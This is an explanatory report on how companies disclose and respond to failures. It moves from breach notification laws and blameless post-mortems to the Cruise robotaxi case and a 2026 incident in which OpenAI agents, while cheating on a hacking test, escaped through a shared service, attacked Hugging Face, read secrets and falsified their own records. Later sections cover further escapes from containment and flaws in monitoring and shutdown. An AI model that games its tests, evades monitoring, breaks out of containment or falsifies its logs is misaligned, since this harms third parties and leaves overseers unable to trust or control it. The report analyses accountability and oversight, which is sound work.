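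In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) examined the laws' provisions separately. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a "synthetic" version of that state, a weighted average of states without the provision that closely matched its earlier complaint rates. He used the later difference between the two to estimate the provision's effect.

| Provision | Change in identity theft complaints |
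|---|---|
| A state's first notification law | −5.6% |
| Company must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must notify credit agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| Law covers encrypted data stolen with its key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

Notifying a regulator seems to do more than letting consumers sue, perhaps because a regulator knows what to do with the information. The increase in the last row is odd, and Kesari finds little evidence that it came from extra notices prompting more people to complain. People may also stop reading notices if they receive too many.

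Some of these effects look too large. If breaches cause about a third of identity theft, a 9.6% fall in all complaints implies a fall of more than a quarter in the complaints the laws can affect. States that toughened their laws may also have been fighting identity theft in other ways. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) reports no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no fall in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term. The misuse result is harder to dismiss than the count of breaches, which is weak evidence because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, a disclosure law makes companies report breaches they would once have hidden.

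Fear of losing customers may not be much of an incentive either. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied debit card sales at 302 of its stores over 20 weeks. They compared 188 stores that had a branch of its rival Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could leave only if they had somewhere else to go. They found no evidence that sales fell after the disclosure, but their estimate was imprecise and could not rule out a drop of 15%. Their estimate for customer visits was more precise and made a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. Customers did not leave in large numbers, though even a smaller loss would have mattered to a company with $80 billion a year in store sales.

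### Blameless post-mortems and just culture

After an outage, many software companies hold a "blameless post-mortem", a practice adapted from medicine and aviation that the engineer John Allspaw popularized at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012. The company does not punish the people involved for what they reveal. They reconstruct a timeline, explain what they knew at each point and why their actions made sense to them, list the conditions that contributed, and assign someone to fix each one.

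Suppose the furniture wholesaler held a blameless review after its agent wrongly paid $48,000. The clerk who clicked "approve" could safely say that she hadn't known the amount, and the company would learn that the screen hid it. If she expected to be fired, she might say that she had checked the amount, and the screen would not be fixed.

A "just culture" is more selective about discipline. In the version by the engineer and lawyer David Marx, managers console someone who made an honest slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit without seeing the danger, and discipline someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. For hard cases, the psychologist James Reason proposed considering whether a similarly trained person in the same situation might have done the same. If so, disciplining one employee will probably not prevent the next failure.

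Critics object that blameless reviews can let powerful people escape accountability. An engineer's typing error and an executive's decision to cut the safety team may appear in the same list of "contributing conditions". The executive then gets protection designed for the engineer, despite having had time to think and more control. At Uber, for example, a blameless review could have recorded "only one operator in the car" without identifying who had removed the second operator or what warnings that person had received. The company that caused the harm also runs the review and decides how much to publish.

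An employee who promptly discloses a mistake should not suffer for disclosing it, but neither she nor her manager should gain immunity for a reckless choice that investigators can prove from other evidence. The American reporting system for pilots works roughly this way, since it excludes deliberate violations and lets the FAA act on what it learns from other sources. Even if the employee is protected, her employer can still owe the victim compensation.

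This answers much of the objection, but someone must still decide what was reckless. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that who decides matters more than where the boundary is set. Managers who make that decision themselves will find it easier to see recklessness in a technician's shortcut than in their own budget. For serious failures, a person outside the chain of command should decide, and should examine the decisions about staff, deadlines and access as closely as the last action before the failure.

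### How the law discourages candor and protects repair

A company that wants to be candid with its staff may still fear that its candor will help a plaintiff. American courts generally allow plaintiffs to use a company's statements against it, so a post-mortem containing the sentence "we knew the token was too powerful" could become the main exhibit at a trial.

Companies often respond by having lawyers direct the investigation. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an engineer must still testify about what the agent deleted, but the lawyers may be able to withhold the report that explains why the agent deleted it.

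Legal privilege over an incident report is easy to lose, so lawyers may restrict the report to protect it. After a 2019 breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report. The firm already had a contract for such work, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people in the field and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write down recommendations, or not to write a final report at all. The engineers who must prevent another breach may therefore never read a full explanation of what happened. This conflicts with good incident response, although interviews cannot show how many breaches it causes.

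Repairs get more protection than reports, because Rule 407 generally stops plaintiffs from using them to prove fault. But the rule has three important gaps:

- Many courts apply it to the repair but not to the investigation that led to it. A company can add a confirmation step safely, while the memo explaining why it was needed may reach the jury.
- It covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. If a host adds a weak safeguard in July after one deletion, a customer who loses data in September can use the July change as evidence that the host knew of the danger.
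- Most courts apply it only to repairs by the defendant. If PocketOS sued only Anysphere, Anysphere could point to Railway's new delay on deletions to shift the blame to Railway.

Rule 407 may also change behavior less than its drafters hoped. A company that leaves a known danger in place risks injuring more people and paying punitive damages, so it already has good reason to fix the problem.

Legislators can protect investigations more directly. Under a 2005 federal law, many of the safety reports that hospitals send to specialist organizations are privileged, but patients can still obtain their medical records. The ban on using NTSB reports in damages cases also leaves the facts available. Such protection can disadvantage victims who need an expert's explanation to prove causation. It is easier to justify when victims can get the raw records and do not have to pay for their own investigation.

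### What should carry over to AI companies

People in hospitals and aviation report more failures when reporting is safe. AI companies should therefore protect engineers and outside testers who disclose an agent's failure, including their own part in it. These companies have an advantage over hospitals because agents create logs even when people are afraid to report, but someone still has to read the logs and tell others what they find.

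Anonymity will be harder to provide for reports of AI failures than for aviation reports. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, so NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report without losing the lesson. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a report that hundreds of agents had escaped from a test would identify the developer almost at once. People who report AI failures would need legal protection against retaliation as well as anonymity.

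Pilots also have a personal reason to prevent crashes, because they are on the plane. When an agent deletes a stranger's data, the developer's employees lose nothing directly. Protecting them from punishment is less likely to be enough on its own, so the company should still face outside pressure. Holding the company liable while protecting its employees would preserve the employees' candor and the company's incentive to be careful.

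Michigan's results may transfer poorly to AI developers. A hospital that admits an error usually avoids a lawsuit it might have lost. But an AI developer may owe a victim nothing, because of a contract's liability cap or the rule against recovering purely economic loss, so admitting an error could cost it more than staying silent. Its victims may also be companies with lawyers, or people it cannot identify.

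Experience with breach laws suggests that reports should go to someone who can act on them. That favors an approach like California's SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents to the state, over relying on customers to punish a careless company. But nobody yet has a record of harm by agents comparable to the Federal Trade Commission's record of complaints, so it would be hard to tell whether such reports reduced harm.

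Regulators should also be careful about ranking companies by the number of incidents they report. A developer that reports 80 losses of control may have more dangerous agents than one that reports five, or it may just look harder for incidents. Edmondson's investigators could partly tell the difference because they checked the charts themselves. An outside auditor could do the same by examining a random sample of each developer's logs and counting the unreported incidents.

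## How AI companies handled agent incidents under pressure

Few companies have published enough about their agents' failures for outsiders to judge how they responded. The clearest record of what can happen to a company that hides part of a failure comes from the robotaxi industry, where regulators could demand video and withdraw permits.

### Cruise and its regulators

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

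By the next morning many Cruise employees, including senior ones, knew about the dragging. When they met officials that day they tried to play a video of the whole crash, but poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and showed reporters a video that ended before it.

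| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, with prosecution deferred for three years |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, very little for General Motors. Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise soon stopped driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, though it cited cost and competition.

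Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, but it did find that they were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Pressure from the press thus seems to have encouraged them to tell the part of the story that helped Cruise. The company later admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

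### Warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They had exploited flaws in a shared software service, which let them reach the internet and exchange messages while they looked for ways to cheat on a hacking test. People at OpenAI had seen parts of this behavior for weeks. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did | Outside pressure |
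|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Did not make its significance clear to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident | None known |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in the hacking test | Let the test continue | None known |
| July 5 | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took it offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 | None known |
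| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in by an unknown attacker | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | Hugging Face's public notice |
| July 19–20 | A new alert, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own investigation |

OpenAI's monitoring worked on June 27. Responders learned that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI responded faster on July 5 and told the service's maker about a flaw the next day, but the company treated the problem mainly as a fault in one piece of software. The agents were back on the internet by July 8, a day after testing resumed.

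According to OpenAI, an internal team and the on-call staff saw the early signs, but leaders did not understand how significant the signs were. The on-call staff could have been blamed for this, as Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone would predict. OpenAI instead blamed its procedures for escalating concerns, which is fairer to the staff. But its account gives the date testing resumed without naming anyone who approved it.

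### From detection to a full account

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on July 20 and the public on July 21. It disclosed this quickly once it had connected its agents to the attack, but Hugging Face was already close to making the same connection. When OpenAI called, Hugging Face said its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Tom's Hardware reported that Hugging Face had also ended the attack without OpenAI's help, two days after detecting it. Keeping quiet would probably have gained OpenAI only a few days, so its prompt disclosure is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody else could find out.

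OpenAI's first disclosure was short, and *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes calls for a fuller account growing by July 24. Days later Hugging Face published an analysis that ran to 23 printed pages, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts with OpenAI's seven bullet points. OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for saying little in the first week because it was still finding and shutting down copies of the models involved. It presented some findings at Black Hat, a security conference, in early August and published the technical report on August 26, 36 days after the first disclosure.

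Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Despite this pressure, OpenAI admitted in its technical report that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that the agents had also read 956 secrets stored in its own systems.

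OpenAI described its handling of early signals in two ways on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission that OpenAI fell short of a standard. No public source explains the difference, which may be accidental, but the blog post's wording would be more useful to a plaintiff.

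OpenAI also wrote in the blog post that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitor for the investigation using hindsight about this incident, so the retrospective test may overstate the monitor's performance. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, which did not happen on June 27.

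### METR's investigation

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. The first visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice so it could answer questions and supply more complete data. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

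METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had also found ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained false entries, though on a small scale. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an agent's transcript to assign responsibility.

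The investigation was described as independent, but OpenAI set its dates and could redact anything that was not already public. The researchers said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable.

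METR also acknowledged a conflict of interest, which outside investigators seldom do. METR depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outside investigators after the next incident. It wrote that this had affected its choices about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

The most important limit of METR's outside review, for questions of accountability, was its scope. It covered what the agents did, but not OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, or the earlier incidents in training. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of its employees' choices, including the decisions to continue testing in June and resume it in July.

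METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyze their training data. That access would help explain why agents misbehave, but investigators would also need to interview staff and read their messages to find out why people let a test continue.

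### Pauses, another escape and new rules

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would pause some training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and required monitoring of many more internal tests. It put the computing cost of its monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Such costly changes are better evidence of a real response than a promise would be. But that month OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), another AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor.

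For the most severe alerts, one of the new rules required responders to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On September 20, a model in a restricted training environment found a gap in its network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

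An escape from a restricted environment looks like the kind of severe alert the 30-minute rule was meant for, so OpenAI apparently broke its own rule within a month. Still, its delay of under three hours in September was an improvement on June, when a test continued for eight days after an alert, until an outage forced OpenAI to act. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until October 1.

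OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the system itself goes down. This addresses the failed shutdown in September, but it would not have helped in June, when nobody decided to intervene.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the current rules. The most advanced models now train without live internet access, while OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers. A model must pass one review before employees can use it and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so they may not yet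 be as rigorous as those in aviation.

The testing seems serious. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists ways its test agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. Publishing those results gives critics material, but such evidence would also let outsiders judge whether the barriers work.

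### OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents

On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In some, models had hidden mistakes or used leaked passwords. It also introduced a disclosure procedure (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can report a suspected incident. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. An employee who thinks an incident should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

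The procedure is weakest for complex cases involving third parties, where other people have the most at stake. These cases generally go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no deadline. Taking longer can be justified, for example to give a victim time to fix a flaw before others learn of it. But OpenAI could promise to tell the victim privately within days, even if the public report took months.

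In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. Public accounts do not show when OpenAI discovered the intrusion, so the delay could be due to poor detection or slow disclosure.

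Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because models had improved faster than OpenAI expected and because there were "things internally that we can change and improve". The first reason resembles the excuse that the incidents could not have been foreseen, but Chen did not use it to dismiss the second.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into three organizations. Anthropic found incidents by reviewing its past evaluations, but the review missed one at first.

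Anthropic could have missed the incident without trying to hide it, since a developer may have to search thousands of long transcripts for behavior it did not expect. METR had trouble doing this even when it knew which attack to look for. The mistake shows that the number of incidents a company reports finding is only a minimum.

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web. That could be right if its safeguards were better than OpenAI's, but outsiders can't easily check because each company was describing its own controls.

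Google initially decided not to publish its own review, so outsiders could not tell whether it had found few incidents or many. The decision also put competitors that disclosed their incidents at a disadvantage, because they attracted headlines about hacking while Google did not. Withholding findings can be legitimate if publication would expose a victim or an unrepaired flaw, but a developer can usually remove those details.

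Incident counts have since become even harder to interpret. Lotz noted that by late September there were reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic agent behavior. Many may be trivial or false alarms.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. In an open letter on October 8, the researchers denied mishandling information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They said the way people had talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

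OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

Korbak wrote that the stated reason for dismissal was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

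Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets and unpublished security flaws, and inviting METR in does not entitle every employee to send METR whatever they like. But OpenAI has not publicly identified a document or message that violated the policy.

The effect on other employees may be the same whoever is right. An engineer who knows that an alert went unanswered may have heard that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with METR, but not what they did wrong. If METR asks about the alert, the engineer's safest choice is to say nothing or refer the question to a lawyer. The research on hospitals and aviation suggests that people report less when they fear punishment. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three researchers, by publishing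 a rule on what staff may tell an outside investigator and letting the investigator question them without a manager present.

It isn't known whether staff have become less open. The researchers' letter is evidence of their concern, and they have a personal stake in the dispute. A later METR report could provide better evidence if it recorded which employees METR asked to interview and how many agreed.

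### Laws on incident reports and audits

These disclosures were largely voluntary. Three states have passed laws that will make some of them compulsory.

| Law | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |

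California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident and shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement for large developers as the first of its kind in any state.

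The deadlines would have changed little in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and told the public the next day, well inside both limits. The harmful delay came earlier, when people saw warning signs but did not recognize what they meant, and a reporting deadline does little to prevent that.

SB 53 also covers fewer incidents than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. The law defines these mainly as events that kill or injure people or that bring about a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, but it might qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, since the agents falsified some of their records. That clause requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe and excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI could dispute that the risk was materially greater, but the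 exclusion probably wouldn't apply because its test was designed to measure hacking. The PocketOS deletion would almost certainly not qualify.

Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The exemption encourages candor, and research on data breaches suggests that telling a regulator can be more useful than telling customers. However, the law does not require a developer whose agents break into another company to notify that company. Hugging Face could have been left not knowing who attacked it even after the state had been told.

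The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not give the same protection to employees who tell a private evaluator such as METR. A safety researcher might therefore be safer reporting a problem to the government than discussing it with an evaluator the company had invited in. Legislators could extend the protection to good-faith disclosures to an approved evaluator that keeps trade secrets confidential.

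Audits could address failures that deadlines miss. An auditor could pick 50 past alerts at random, check how long each took to reach someone with the power to stop the job, and ask why the job continued. Such a check at OpenAI in early July might have caught the June 27 decision. An audit that only compared a company's conduct with its published framework could be much weaker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes a risk process that covers models the company has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally, and an internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

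OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI may benefit from national rules because they would also bind its competitors, but that is no reason to reject them.

### Whether pressure improved the responses

Cruise and OpenAI are the only two cases with enough detail for a close comparison.

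| Question | Cruise | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When did people inside know of a serious problem? | Within hours of the crash | More than six weeks before the breach |
| What did the company first disclose? | The collision, without the dragging | Its agents' involvement, with few details |
| Who investigated? | A law firm it hired, regulators and prosecutors | OpenAI, advisers it hired, and METR within a limited scope |
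| What changed? | It lost its permits and its chief executive | It paused training twice and rebuilt its monitoring and containment |
| What penalty followed? | About $2.1 million in fines | None known by early December 2026 |

OpenAI responded better once outsiders were watching. Before July 16 it received three sets of warnings, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed. After that date it stopped the tests, delayed its largest training run and published incidents that had gone undisclosed for months. By late September it faced a Senate investigation and lawsuits, and its second pause was broader than its first.

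Pressure may not fully explain OpenAI's fixes. The breach also showed the company what its agents could do, and even without critics it would have had reason to fix systems from which agents had stolen its own passwords. It had begun some of the work on monitoring and training before July. Because OpenAI learned what its agents could do in the same week that it came under pressure, its record cannot show how much each contributed.

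Cruise was under pressure too, and it still concealed the dragging. The difference may be how much others could discover on their own. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet. Cruise's regulators depended on the company for the full video, at least at first. The Australian intrusion is consistent with this explanation, since the authorities apparently did not know about it until OpenAI told them. Three incidents are too few to establish the explanation, but if it is right, giving regulators and victims independent access to evidence would encourage candor more than larger fines for silence would.

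The threat of a penalty large enough to matter to the company probably also helps. California could take Cruise's cars off the road, whereas a $1 million fine would hardly affect a developer that spends billions on computing. But a harsher penalty also gives the company more reason to hide an incident, so it works best when someone else is likely to discover it.

These cases are public because someone discovered the failure or the company disclosed it, so they exclude any developer that ignored a warning, had a harmful incident and kept it secret. Most of the dates and explanations come from the companies, which had lawsuits or investigations to consider when they wrote them. The cases help identify weak points, such as an alert that nobody was required to act on, but they cannot show how often pressure makes companies more careful.
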